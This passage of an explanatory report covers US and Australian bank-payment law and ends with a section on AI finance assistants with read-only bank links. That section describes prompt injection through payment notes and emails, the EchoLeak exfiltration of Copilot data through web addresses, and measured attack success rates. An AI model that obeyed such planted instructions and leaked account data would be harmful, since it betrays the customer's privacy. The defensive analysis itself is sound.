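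She bears none of the loss. Regulation E's first two limits on her liability depend on the loss or theft of an "access device". Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* quotes the definition as a card, code or other means by which she can start transfers, and the thief used none of these. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives a matching example, in which the customer owes nothing for a $200 debit if she reports it within 60 days after the bank sends the statement.

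But if he steals her online banking password and sends the money himself, her share of the loss depends on when she learned of the theft and when she reported it. This rule appears in *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* on eCFR, the government's online copy.

| How the thief took $800 | When she reports it | Her largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| With her account number alone | Within 60 days of the statement | $0 |
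| With her stolen password | Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| With her stolen password, before those two days had passed | Later, but within 60 days of the statement | $50 |
| With her stolen password, after those two days had passed | Later, but within 60 days of the statement | $500 |
| By either method, more than 60 days after the statement that showed an earlier theft | Only after this second theft | $800 |

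The bank can charge her the $500 or the final $800 only if it establishes that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. It must also have told her about these limits beforehand, or she owes nothing.

Carelessness does not raise these amounts, according to the CFPB's comment, even if the customer writes her PIN on her card. Under PSD2, the customer in the €800 example could lose the whole amount through gross negligence. But European law normally requires the refund by the end of the next business day, while the shopper in Ohio may wait two weeks for a provisional credit.

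Regulation E may protect a customer less if she gives someone her password than if she loses it. It generally treats transfers by a person to whom she gave her access device as authorised until she tells the bank to stop them. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* make an exception for a criminal who obtained the login by deception. It is less clear how the rule applies to a dishonest employee of an aggregator to which she willingly gave her password.

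The customer's deadline is later than her bank's. Her bank can return an unauthorised consumer debit through the network for 60 days after settlement, so if the $800 debit settled on 3 March, the bank has until around 2 May. She can report it until 30 May and still owe nothing. If she reports it on 20 May, her bank must bear the loss or claim against the thief's bank for breach of its guarantee, which takes longer than an automatic return.

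### Account numbers a bank can cancel

If a thief has a customer's real account number, the thorough remedy is to close the account and move her salary and bills to a new one. Chase, PNC and US Bank now offer a milder remedy. When she links her account through the bank's own login page, the bank supplies a tokenised account number, which works for ACH debits but not for wire transfers or cheques. Because each app or shop gets a different number, Trustly's *Tokenized Account Numbers (TANs)* describes these numbers as a way to revoke a single connection's ability to initiate payments. Plaid notes that Chase does not share the full real number through its interface.

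The banks differ in what happens next, according to Stripe's *Manage bank accounts with Tokenized Account Numbers*, a payment company's guide for developers.

| Bank | Can the customer cancel the number? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | Yes, in its online Security Center | After six months or a year, if she chose that limit when she connected |
| PNC | Yes, in online banking | Not at present |
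| US Bank | No | No |

Chase introduced the choice of six months, one year or "always" in stages between 21 August and 2 November 2026. It sets no default, so customers have to pick. The earliest numbers will expire in February 2027, and shops that use them to collect monthly payments will have to ask customers to log in again or lose the payments.

In August 2025, PNC began to expire these numbers a year after customers had linked their accounts, whether or not anyone had asked for that. Stripe's *Prevent ACH payment and payout failures* warned businesses that payments using the expired numbers would fail. PNC soon paused the policy but did not restore the numbers that had already expired, so it in effect cancelled payments its customers had authorised.

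Tokenised account numbers partly restore the split between read access and payment access, because a bank can end a company's ability to debit an account without ending its data connection. According to Stripe's guide, an account can still supply fresh data after its tokenised number has expired.

It is more troubling when payment access outlasts read access. At PNC, the data connection lapses after a year unless the customer renews it, but the account number keeps working. At US Bank, according to Plaid, the number keeps working even if the customer revokes the connection. A shopper who disconnects a shop she no longer trusts would stop it from seeing her account, but it could still debit her. Stripe's service separates the two in the same way. Stripe tells businesses in *Disconnect a Financial Connections account* that the linked payment method stays usable, and warns customers in *How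 can I disconnect my connected bank account?* that subscriptions may continue unless they also contact the business.

A tokenised account number also has no limit on the amount or the payee. Plaid says any ACH processor can use it in place of the real number, so a thief who stole it from the shop could submit an $800 debit through a different company. The bank could at least tell from the number which connection had leaked, and at Chase or PNC the customer could cancel it without disturbing her other payments. A British bank that holds a mandate for a variable recurring payment would refuse the order because the payee and the amount would not match the mandate.

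Dishonest customers can also exploit cancellation. The shop may send the coat before the $120 debit has cleared. If the buyer cancels the number that evening, the bank returns the debit and the shop isn't paid for the coat.

Tokenisation's other weakness is incomplete coverage. Thousands of American banks still supply the real account number, cheques already have it printed on them, and customers can type it in by hand.

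### Launches, fees and instant payments in 2026

Far more Americans say they would use pay-by-bank than have used it. PYMNTS's *Flywire and Trustly Bring Open Banking Partnership to US* (2026) reports a survey, made with Trustly, in which 46% of consumers said they would use open banking payments for at least one kind of purchase. Of those, 11% had done so, which is about 5% of all consumers. Some people may have paid this way without recognising the name, but Trustly sells the service and had no motive to understate its use. The same article reports about 15 million British users, including businesses, which is equal to almost a third of the number of adults.

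Merchants have a strong reason to promote pay-by-bank, because accepting an American credit card often costs them around 2% of the sale, or $16 on an $800 purchase. As in Britain, rewards and the right to dispute a purchase give customers reason to keep using their cards. Regulation E covers unauthorised debits but does not let customers dispute a payment because a shop failed to deliver.

Large bills are a natural place to start, since the fee on them is high. In August 2026 Flywire, which processes payments such as cross-border bills, extended its use of Trustly to the United States and Canada (Flywire, 2026). Payers log in to their banks through Trustly's interface, much as Swedish shoppers did before PSD2, and Trustly checks the balance immediately. For cross-border payments, Flywire also manages the funds while a bank can still reverse the debit, so that its clients can count on the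 money. A company has to absorb the risk of reversal because the payment is a pull.

The United States has two instant payment networks, RTP, which the bank-owned company The Clearing House opened in 2017, and FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023. Both carry only push payments. A shop that knows a customer's account number can use them to send her a refund within seconds but cannot use them to take her money. To be paid, it needs her to order her bank to send the money, for example by approving a request in her banking app. The bank shows her the amount and the payee before she approves, a step that a debit leaves out. This works only if her bank supports such requests.

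Banks' charges for data may slow pay-by-bank down. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase reached agreements under which Plaid and other aggregators pay for access to its customers' data. The design of such fees matters as much as the level, because a fee per request would fall hardest on shops that check a customer's balance before each debit. If a bank charged ten cents per request, a shop that fetched the account number once would pay ten cents for years of weekly purchases, while a shop that also checked the balance before each debit would pay $5.20 a year more.

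The CFPB's data-rights rule of October 2024 would have banned such fees and required banks to share enough information for authorised companies to start payments, while leaving the payments themselves to existing law. A federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites it. Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* reports that a new proposal went to the White House for review in August 2026. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) says the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on fees. On 1 September, Ward (2026), in *What Nonbank Lenders Should Watch In 'Open Banking' Redo*, still described the rewrite as forthcoming. Experts quoted by Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, expect either banks or financial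 technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

### What is quicker, and what is left to contract

A shop that already collects by ACH can offer pay-by-bank by adding an aggregator's window to its checkout. Neither company needs the regulator's authorisation, €50,000 in capital or insurance that Europe requires of payment initiation companies. After the first login, the shopper can buy again with one click, and the amount can change each time. A European initiation company normally has to send her back to her bank for every purchase, unless an exemption applies.

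For the customer, the American loss rules make up for much of what the missing licence would provide. Her bank is responsible to her no matter who submitted the debit, even if she was careless. The American case is decent evidence that a regulator who had to choose between licensing payment companies and making banks refund promptly should choose refunds. It is weaker evidence on prevention, because every safeguard except the first login operates after the money has left.

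Suppose the thief got the shopper's account number from an aggregator's servers. Her bank can recover the $800 from the bank that submitted the debit, and that bank can pursue its own client. Neither step reaches the aggregator, because it took no part in the debit. PSD2 gives the refunding bank a statutory claim against another payment company responsible for the loss. An American bank would need a term in its contract with the aggregator, or would have to sue and prove where the number came from. Tokenised account numbers make this easier to prove because each connection gets a different one.

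Access also depends on contracts between banks and aggregators. While nobody can enforce the federal rule, a bank that dislikes an aggregator's price or security can threaten to cut it off. If the bank does so, its customers can no longer pay by bank at checkouts that rely on that aggregator. A bank tired of disputes may also accept lax terms, since no rule sets a minimum, and a small bank has little power to insist on better ones from an aggregator that connects thousands of institutions.

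## Australia's plan to add action initiation to the Consumer Data Right

Australia has a law for accrediting companies to act on a customer's behalf, but no company can use it yet. The United States, by contrast, lets companies take bank payments without a licence for payment initiation.

The law extends the Consumer Data Right, or CDR, which Parliament created in 2019. Under this scheme a customer can tell a business that holds her data to give read access to an accredited company, such as a budgeting app. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) accredits these companies. The four largest banks began sharing data in July 2020 and other banks a year later. Energy retailers followed, and non-bank lenders had joined by July 2026 (Tchetchenian, *Non-banks plugged into open banking data grid*, 2026).

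### The case for letting companies act

Suppose a customer keeps A$20,000 in a savings account that pays 2%, and a comparison app with read access finds one that pays 4%. The app can tell her that she is missing out on A$400 a year in interest, but she has to open the new account, move the money and close the old account herself. The comparison website Finder makes this complaint in *Where next for the Consumer Data Right?*, arguing that read-only access shows people how they spend without letting them act on it.

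In January 2020 the government asked Scott Farrell, who had led an earlier review of open banking, to study how the scheme should grow. His final report, the Australian Treasury's *Inquiry into Future Directions for the Consumer Data Right* (2020), contains 100 recommendations. The main one was to add action initiation, which would let accredited companies apply for and manage products with the customer's consent. Farrell recommended starting with banking, including payments.

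The plan's timing was odd because banks had only just begun to share data. Richards (2026) notes in *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse* that the government had asked Farrell how to add actions, not whether to, and that Farrell's report has no cost-benefit analysis of the actions it suggests. The government accepted the idea in December 2021 and introduced a bill in November 2022. The Senate passed the bill on 15 August 2024, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons.

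### What the 2024 Act requires

Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2024* does not itself allow any action. Several things would have to happen before the customer in Brisbane could have her app close the old savings account.

1. The minister declares "closing a savings account" to be a type of action, and names the classes of business that must accept instructions for it. Before that, the Treasury has to consult, and the ACCC and the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy, have to analyse the proposal.
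2. The government writes rules on how a customer makes a valid request, how the app prepares an instruction, and when each expires.
3. The app obtains accreditation that covers this type of action.
4. The customer makes her request and the app sends the instruction to her bank. An app that sends one without a valid request faces a financial penalty.
5. The bank closes the account, provided that it ordinarily closes such accounts for its customers.

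A bank in a class the minister has named can't opt out. Other businesses can apply to take part.

The bank must treat the instruction much as if it came from the customer herself. If it normally charges A$30 to close a term deposit early, it may charge her no more than A$30 when she uses the app. It may charge a fee for processing the instruction only if the rules for that type of action allow one, and the ACCC can replace an unreasonable fee.

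PSD2 has a single role for starting payments, whereas Australian accreditation would depend on the type of action. An app with permission only to update addresses could not close accounts. The Act does not limit the amount an instruction can involve, so a cap on payments would have to come from the rules or the bank's own checks.

An app that only initiates actions would still get some read access. The Act lets it collect information from the bank at the customer's request so that it can give the instruction, and privacy rules govern what it does with that information.

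### The instruction and the action

The Act regulates instructions to perform an action, while existing law governs the action itself. The scheme's rules cannot require a bank to perform an action in a particular way. The bank therefore keeps its normal fraud checks, and a lender that receives a loan application can still assess the applicant and refuse the loan.

This kept the Act short, but on Richards's reading it also means the rules probably can't set a deadline for completing an action. If a bank takes ten days to close an account for a customer who asks in person, it can take ten days when the request comes through an app.

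The Act also leaves open whether the bank has to confirm a request with the customer. The rules may prescribe a sequence of exchanges between the app, the bank and the customer, but nobody has written those rules. This matters more than most of the details Parliament settled, because without confirmation the bank has to rely on the app alone to know that the customer authorised the request.

The liability rules divide at the same point. An app that gives a valid instruction in good faith and in line with the scheme is not liable for giving it, and a bank has the same protection for processing it. Neither is protected for how the bank carries out the action. If the app has a customer's old account closed before her rent has left it, and she owes a late fee, the app's protection could depend on whether it met its separate duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly".

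The answer is even less clear for payments. Australia's ePayments Code makes banks liable for some unauthorised electronic payments. Richards asks whether the Act's protection would override the code when an instruction complied with the scheme's rules. PSD2 avoids this problem by covering the order, its execution and the refund in one law.

### More than payments

The Parliament of Australia's summary of the law gives four examples of possible actions: making a payment, opening and closing an account, switching provider, and updating personal details. Few countries go this far. Richards cites Cambridge researchers who counted 55 countries with action initiation, but that count seems to refer mainly to payments.

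Updating personal details moves no money, but a thief who can change the telephone number on an account may then receive the bank's security codes. PSD2 requires strong customer authentication for risky remote changes like this one, as well as for payments.

The difficulty with most other actions is that existing law already regulates the step the Act calls an instruction, and Richards discusses the main examples.

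| Action | Existing rules that also cover the instruction |
|---|---|
| Open a bank account | The app probably needs a financial services licence; the bank must verify the customer's identity and check that she is in the product's target market |
| Switch energy supplier | The new supplier must disclose its terms and get her explicit written consent |
| Refinance a mortgage | The app probably needs a credit licence and must act in her best interests; the lender must oversee the brokers it uses |
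| Make a payment | The ePayments Code, planned licences for payment companies, and the payment network's own rules |

The conflict arises, for example, with identity checks. Under Australia's money-laundering rules, a bank may rely on another company's identity check only if the two have a written agreement and the bank regularly reviews the other company's procedures. But the Act requires a bank to accept instructions from any company with the right accreditation, even without such an agreement. The Act does create an automatic contract between them, but it only obliges them to follow the technical standards. The bank would therefore have to check the new customer itself, outside the app, which would remove much of the convenience.

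The Data Standards Body, which writes the scheme's technical standards, has tested two of these actions on paper with companies from the relevant industries. In the energy exercise, participants concluded that retailers would not rely on a customer's consent under the scheme without protection from compliance risks. In the mortgage exercise, they expected compliance to cost more than the technical work. Many participants would have had to pay for the changes, so their answers may partly reflect reluctance, but the legal overlaps they described are real.

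Richards also objects to the terms "read access" and "write access". They come from software, where writing means changing an entry in a database, and she thinks they make complicated dealings look simple. A mortgage application changes a database, but it also triggers duties for the lender, the broker and anyone who recommended the loan.

She concludes that regulation cannot cleanly separate instructions from actions without adding complexity. That seems too strong, since she describes progress in Brazil, which is extending its open banking rules to let customers move personal loans between lenders. Brazil's central bank put the consumer protections into the open banking rule, and only the original lender has to take part. It could do this partly because it regulates both open banking and consumer credit. In Australia, four bodies run the Consumer Data Right, and others regulate credit and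 money laundering.

### No action declared

By February 2026, 18 months after the Act passed, the government had produced no draft rules, technical standards or accreditation process for actions, according to Richards. There was no known declaration of an action type by late 2026. Work has continued on the data-sharing part of the scheme. According to IT Brief Australia, the Treasury has consulted on three changes, covering consent to share data with third parties, the appointment of representatives, and an exemption for smaller banks.

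The government had signalled the delay before the Act passed. *Assistant Treasurer Stephen Jones' speech to CEDA*, an economic policy forum, announced a "reset" of the scheme on 9 August 2024. Jones, the minister responsible, called the scheme "a good idea, badly executed" and the bill "simply the first step", and said further work would have to show which actions had value. The Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government to reset Consumer Data Right* (2024) adds that the government "will not rush to declare new action types" until the scheme is back on track, but gives no date or measurable target.

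### What data sharing cost, and how few used it

The government's main reasons were the high cost and low use of data sharing. Richards, a consultant, had examined the cost in the Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right Compliance Costs Review* (2023), based on 26 interviews with companies and government agencies. Estimates of the total cost per business required to share data ranged from under A$1 million to well over A$100 million, far above the government's original expectations. One cause was constant change to the scheme, which had gone through 20 versions of its technical standards since sharing began in mid-2020. Banks told Richards they feared another large bill for action initiation.

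Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024), which the Australian Banking Association commissioned, reported that 0.31% of bank customers, or about 174,000, were sharing data at the end of 2023. It estimated that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the scheme since 2018, which works out to roughly A$8,600 for each of those customers.

The 0.31% figure slightly understates the scheme's popularity. It implies about 56 million bank customers, twice Australia's population, presumably because someone with accounts at three banks is counted three times. The 174,000 figure is a little under 1% of adults, which is still very low after more than three years.

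Of the 404,000 data-sharing arrangements that existed at some point in 2023, 51% had lapsed or been cancelled by the end of the year. Some customers may have needed to share their data only once, for example to apply for a loan, but Accenture thought that few companies offered services of that kind and that weak or unrenewed services were the likelier cause.

According to FST Media's *Four years in, CDR uptake remains 'disappointingly low'*, the Consumer Data Right accounted for 1.1% of operating costs at mid-tier banks and 0.4% at the largest ones, and about 97% of the banks' spending on it went on compliance. The banks argue that this money could have paid for technology their customers wanted more.

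### The fintech firms' reply

FinTech Australia's *Policy Update* (2024) reports that Rehan D'Almeida, chief executive of the financial technology (fintech) industry association, contested the integrity of Accenture's data and called on the government to publish factual figures. His concern about the source was reasonable, because the banks paid for the review, supplied the data and had an interest in showing that the scheme had failed. But Richards's review for the Treasury also described very low use, though it relied on interviews rather than a count.

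Companies that receive the data blamed the banks for part of the low use. They told Richards that poor data quality, awkward screens and slow responses were holding their products back, and that the banks had little reason to fix these problems because they seldom used the data themselves. The banks and these companies both complained about strict limits on using information derived from the data.

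Low use can be an argument for or against adding actions. If Australians see little value in sharing their data, forcing banks to build another interface would waste money. If they lose interest because an app can find a better account but can't move them to it, as Finder argues, delaying actions prolongs the problem. The available figures don't show which is the case. The government could test this cheaply, because the Act lets the minister choose which banks must take part. The minister could declare one simple action for the four largest banks, with each bank confirming every request with its customer. This would show whether people use apps more when the apps can act.

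### PayTo

Australia already has another route for payments called PayTo, which lets a business collect money from a customer's account under a mandate that she approves in her banking app. PayTo launched in 2022, while the government was still drafting its bill, and runs on the New Payments Platform, the industry's real-time payment network, which opened in 2018.

Suppose a gym wants to collect A$60 a month. Its payment company sends the proposed mandate through the network to the customer's bank, which shows her the payee and the terms. If she approves, the gym can request each payment, and the money arrives within seconds. The bank checks each request against the mandate, much as a British bank does for a variable recurring payment. The customer can pause or cancel the mandate in her banking app.

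PayTo covers much of what a payment action under the Consumer Data Right would do. FinTech Australia said in its own 2022 submission, which Richards quotes, that PayTo "already allows for similar payment initiation functionality". Jones promised that the government would use its payment reforms alongside the scheme rather than replicate them. Some companies still wanted a payment action, and the payments firm Zepto asked for it to come first.

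How much PayTo weakens the case for a payment action depends on how many businesses and customers use it, since it would be a poor substitute for a legal right of access if most billers ignored it. The network it runs on reaches nearly every bank account, and by 2023 Accenture counted 18.6 million registered PayIDs, the telephone numbers and email addresses that people use to receive money over the network. Those registrations show that Australians use the network, but not how many have agreed to PayTo mandates.

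The two routes also give outside companies different rights. To use PayTo, a company must follow the network's rules and find a bank or payment provider that will connect it, whereas under action initiation an accredited company could send instructions to any bank in a declared class without that bank's agreement. Richards suggests that companies that struggle to get access should ask the network's operator, and if necessary the payments regulator, to change the network's terms. That would be quicker than a new legal scheme, but it would cover only payments, because PayTo cannot be used to open an account, switch energy supplier or change an address.

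## AI agents that can only read: what the restriction prevents and what it does not

Australian apps can read a bank account but cannot yet act on it. By late 2026, customers in the United States could similarly link their bank accounts to general-purpose AI assistants from Perplexity, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which could move money through the link. This restriction protects the money well but the data much less, because an assistant that reads text written by strangers may follow hidden instructions to disclose the data.

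### Four assistants and their view of the account

ChatGPT can see the widest range of financial data. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), it can access balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but not full account numbers. The service began in May with Pro subscribers and now includes free users. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT cannot make trades, change retirement contributions, or open or close accounts. Users can also connect their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau.

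On 5 November, Anthropic opened a trial that lets paying subscribers connect their bank accounts to Claude. Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026) lists the data Claude receives, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reports that Claude cannot access investment holdings. On 13 November, Google connected its assistant Gemini to Google Wallet, its app for cards and tickets. Goel (2026), in *Manage money better with AI*, quotes Google's assurance that Gemini "can't move, manage, or invest your money". Perplexity, an AI search company, had added connections to checking, savings and loan accounts in April, according to Plaid (2026). PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights* describes that link as read-only too.

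| Assistant | What it may see | Can it pay through the link? | Who stands between it and the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Balances, transactions, investments, debts; a credit report if the user adds one | No | Plaid; Experian for the credit report |
| Claude | Balances, credit limits, up to 24 months of transactions, the last four digits of the account number | No | Plaid |
| Gemini | Payment methods and other data in Google Wallet; bank and card accounts if the user links them | No | Google Wallet and Plaid |
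| Perplexity | Bank accounts, credit cards, loans and brokerage accounts | No | Plaid |

In the United States, a customer's full account and routing numbers are enough to attempt a debit, so hiding part of the account number matters as much as making access read-only. ChatGPT and Claude don't get the full numbers from Plaid, but an assistant that also searches her email might find them on an old invoice.

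The companies differ more in what they do with the data afterwards. Anthropic says it does not train its models on conversations in Claude's finance hub. OpenAI applies the user's general setting, which allows training unless she changes it, as Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* points out. Infobae's *Google habilitó que Gemini lea las compras y cuentas bancarias* (2026), summarising Google's help page, reports that Google does not train Gemini directly on Wallet data. But if the user lets Google save her activity, it trains on summaries, extracts and inferences drawn from her transactions, after reducing the personal data in them. People also review some of the data from connected apps, and Google advises users not to connect anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

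Disconnecting an account doesn't undo all of this. OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, but the user has to delete past conversations herself. Gemini users can delete their activity history, except for the parts that human reviewers have already reviewed.

OpenAI also intends to go beyond reading. It describes a future in which a user gets a credit card recommendation and applies for the card inside ChatGPT, with help from partners such as the financial software company Intuit. The current limit is therefore a product decision that OpenAI can change.

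### Where a read-only limit can sit

Suppose a customer asks an assistant how much she spent on electricity last year. The assistant finds an unpaid bill and mistakenly tries to pay it. Whether the payment goes through depends on where the read-only limit is enforced.

The read-only restriction may be part of the model's instructions, for example a sentence telling it never to make payments. A language model usually follows such a sentence but can misread it, lose track of it in a long task, or follow text that contradicts it. If the model has a working payment tool, nothing else stops the payment.

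The limit may also exist only in a tool's description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A tool's maker can set a yes-or-no field called a "read-only hint" to declare that the tool changes nothing, and an application can use this field to decide when to ask the user for approval. But the field is only the maker's claim about its own software, and the MCP specification requires applications to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust.

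Anthropic gives Claude users a similar warning. Its connector directory lists Mercury, an American company that offers business bank accounts, with tools such as getAccountStatements and getTransferMoneyApprovalRequest. Programmers normally use "get" for functions that only fetch something, but only the developer's code determines what a function does. Anthropic writes that it cannot verify that tools "will work as intended or that they won't change".

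A token's scope is a firmer limit, because if the token covers only data, a mistaken payment order fails regardless of the model's confidence. The model also does not need to hold the token, and if it never sees the token, it cannot be tricked into revealing it. Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds software for users, stores each person's Plaid token itself and uses it when the agent or the finished app requests data.

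The bank can also enforce the read-only limit, as European banks do when they check the role in a company's certificate. The bank's check still works if the assistant's maker or the aggregator has a fault in its systems, but not if the bank can't tell the assistant from the customer.

| Where the limit sits | Does it hold if the model errs or someone deceives it? | Who has to get it right |
|---|---|---|
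| Instructions to the model | Not reliably | The model, every time |
| The tool's description | No, since it only describes the tool | The tool's maker |
| The token's scope | Yes | Whoever issues the token and checks it |
| The bank | Yes, if the bank recognises the assistant | The bank |

Each of these limits covers only one route into the account. An assistant with a read-only Plaid link and a web browser could still pay if the customer also gave it her banking password. Bank of America recently warned customers against sharing passwords with AI assistants, according to Keverenge (2026), *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. The German banks made the same complaint about Sofort, because a shared login weakens the separation between read access and payment access.

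Some institutions go further. Charles Schwab, an American brokerage, blocks personal agents that can complete financial tasks on their own and offers its own assistant instead, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic links Claude to Plaid for finance guidance*. An institution can easily enforce such a block against agents it can recognise, but the block also keeps out competitors, as the banks' terms in Germany do.

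*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an agent and states whether to allow each action, deny it or pass it to a person. The file is just another set of instructions if only the model reads it, but it becomes a real limit if separate software reads it and blocks forbidden calls. Mavračić designed the cards for both uses, so a bank or auditor would have to ask which one a company had built.

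### Prompt injection

Even a payment limit that never fails does not stop an assistant from disclosing what it reads. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. A language model receives its user's request, its developer's rules and the documents it has fetched as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words priority over a document's, but nothing in the design guarantees that they will.

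Bank records contain text written by other people. A transfer in euros can carry up to 140 characters of text from the sender, and many American payment apps let the sender add a note. A stranger could send a customer one cent with a note addressed to her AI assistant. The next time she asked about her spending, the assistant would read the note along with the records of her rent and grocery payments.

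In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can tell the agent to send them the data. Willison advised users to avoid the combination, because products that claim to detect most attacks still let some through, and an attacker can keep trying.

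Permission to pay is not one of his three conditions. The bank assistant has private data by design, and the payment notes alone expose it to untrusted content. It could send data out through an email tool, a web search, or a link or image that the user's browser loads from an address the agent has written. An address of 2,000 characters could carry about 65 transactions at 30 characters each.

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

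- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check. The third property covers both payments and messages. A read-only bank link prevents payments, but the agent still has the third property if it can send anything out. Banking law separates reading from paying, whereas Meta's rule puts paying and sending in one category, and its limits depend on what else the agent has been exposed to.

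In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and put some of the material into a web address, which the employee's software then loaded without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers. The attack did not require Copilot to have permission to change files, only to read them and display an answer.

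The conditions can come together in a consumer product such as Gemini. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that lets users choose which apps to connect, such as Gmail and Photos, and the feature now includes Wallet. A user who connects both Gmail and her bank accounts gives one assistant access to her transactions and to an inbox that anyone can send mail to. Google may well have blocked the obvious ways for that data to leak, and nobody has shown an attack on this combination, but the read-only bank link doesn't itself prevent a leak.

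### How often the attacks work

Researchers first measured the problem with fixed test sets. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings, including a bank, and 629 tests that add an attack. In the banking tests, the planted text can appear in the reference of an incoming transfer. The attacks worked against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% once the researchers added an attack detector. The figures come from models that are long out of date, but later researchers still use the tests to compare defences.

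Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks underestimates an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Attackers' success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The study is strong evidence against relying on a filter alone, but weaker evidence about how well a filter stops a thief with little skill who sends the same note to thousands of people.

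Public competitions come closer to real attacks. Andy Zou and colleagues (2025) reported on one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

A later competition, reported by Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues in 2026, tested attacks hidden in material the agent reads. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and left no sign of it in its answer to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have newer successors, which may resist attacks better. Because the attacks had to be concealed, the result is especially relevant to leaks of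 account data, which leave no missing money to alert the customer.

Repeated attempts raise the risk considerably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published the model's results against a set of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations but fail in others even after many attempts.

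These rates don't measure the chance that a thief will steal from a particular bank customer. Competition participants could see whether an attack had worked and try again, but a stranger who sends a payment note may learn nothing unless data arrives. However, he can reach many customers cheaply. At a success rate of 0.5%, notes to 100,000 customers would produce 500 leaks. At one cent each, the notes themselves would cost $1,000.

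### Four cases that the label "read-only" does not settle

An assistant that can only read can still change something. Suppose the customer asks her assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains a link to confirm a new payee. The assistant opens the link to see what it is, and the website treats the visit as her confirmation. By convention, fetching a web page should change nothing, but some sites don't follow it. A well-designed system requires something the assistant can't supply, such as the customer's fingerprint, before it makes the change.

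Reads can also cost money or block access. If a bank charged ten cents per request, an assistant that checked a balance every hour would cost $876 a year. PSD2 prevents one such side effect by banning banks from reserving money after confirming that funds are available.

An assistant that can only read can still disclose private information through a web search. Suppose a customer asks how she could pay for another round of fertility treatment. The assistant sees payments to a clinic and $2,300 in savings in her accounts, and searches the web for "loans for IVF patients in Columbus with $2,300 in savings". The search company now has her medical situation, her city and her savings, and so does any site the assistant sends the same words to. No attacker was involved, and the assistant did what she asked. Software engineers might class a web search as reading because it changes nothing on the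 web, but the query also sends information to an outsider.

A read-only assistant can still cause a payment if the customer follows its advice. A reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Google Gemini access to my spending history through Google Wallet* asked how to get more from a credit card. Gemini suggested comparing prices and then checking the card company's own travel site, where a $500 hotel booking could earn 2,500 miles instead of 625. The price comparison is essential because, if a mile is worth one cent, the extra 1,875 miles are worth $18.75, and the customer would lose money by booking there if the hotel cost $20 more.

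A read-only agent's mistakes can harm a customer even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI warns on its help page that a spending breakdown may count transfers and credit card payments as spending. A customer who buys $2,000 of goods by card and then pays the card bill could appear to have spent $4,000, and might cancel something she can afford. On OpenAI's test of personal finance tasks, which it built with more than 50 finance professionals, the default model scored 79 out of 100. The score combines accuracy and quality, so it doesn't mean that 21% of answers were wrong.

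The loss can be larger when an attacker is involved. Suppose an attacker forges an email saying that the customer's landlord has changed banks, and the assistant repeats this in its summary of her upcoming bills. She then sends $1,400 to the new account herself, and her bank verifies her by fingerprint. American law generally treats such a transfer as authorised, so she probably bears the loss, even though the assistant had no power to move money. OpenAI tells users that they are responsible for their financial decisions. That is reasonable for a bad budgeting tip but hard on a customer who trusted a forged detail that the assistant repeated without a warning.

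**Many small reads can form a profile.** A single pharmacy payment of $32 reveals little, but if a customer makes 60 payments a month, Claude could read up to 1,440 of them over two years. An emailed receipt can name the medicine, and a location history can show the clinic. Fortune (2026) raised this concern when Google introduced Personal Intelligence, noting that someone who broke into one Google account could get information gathered from several services.

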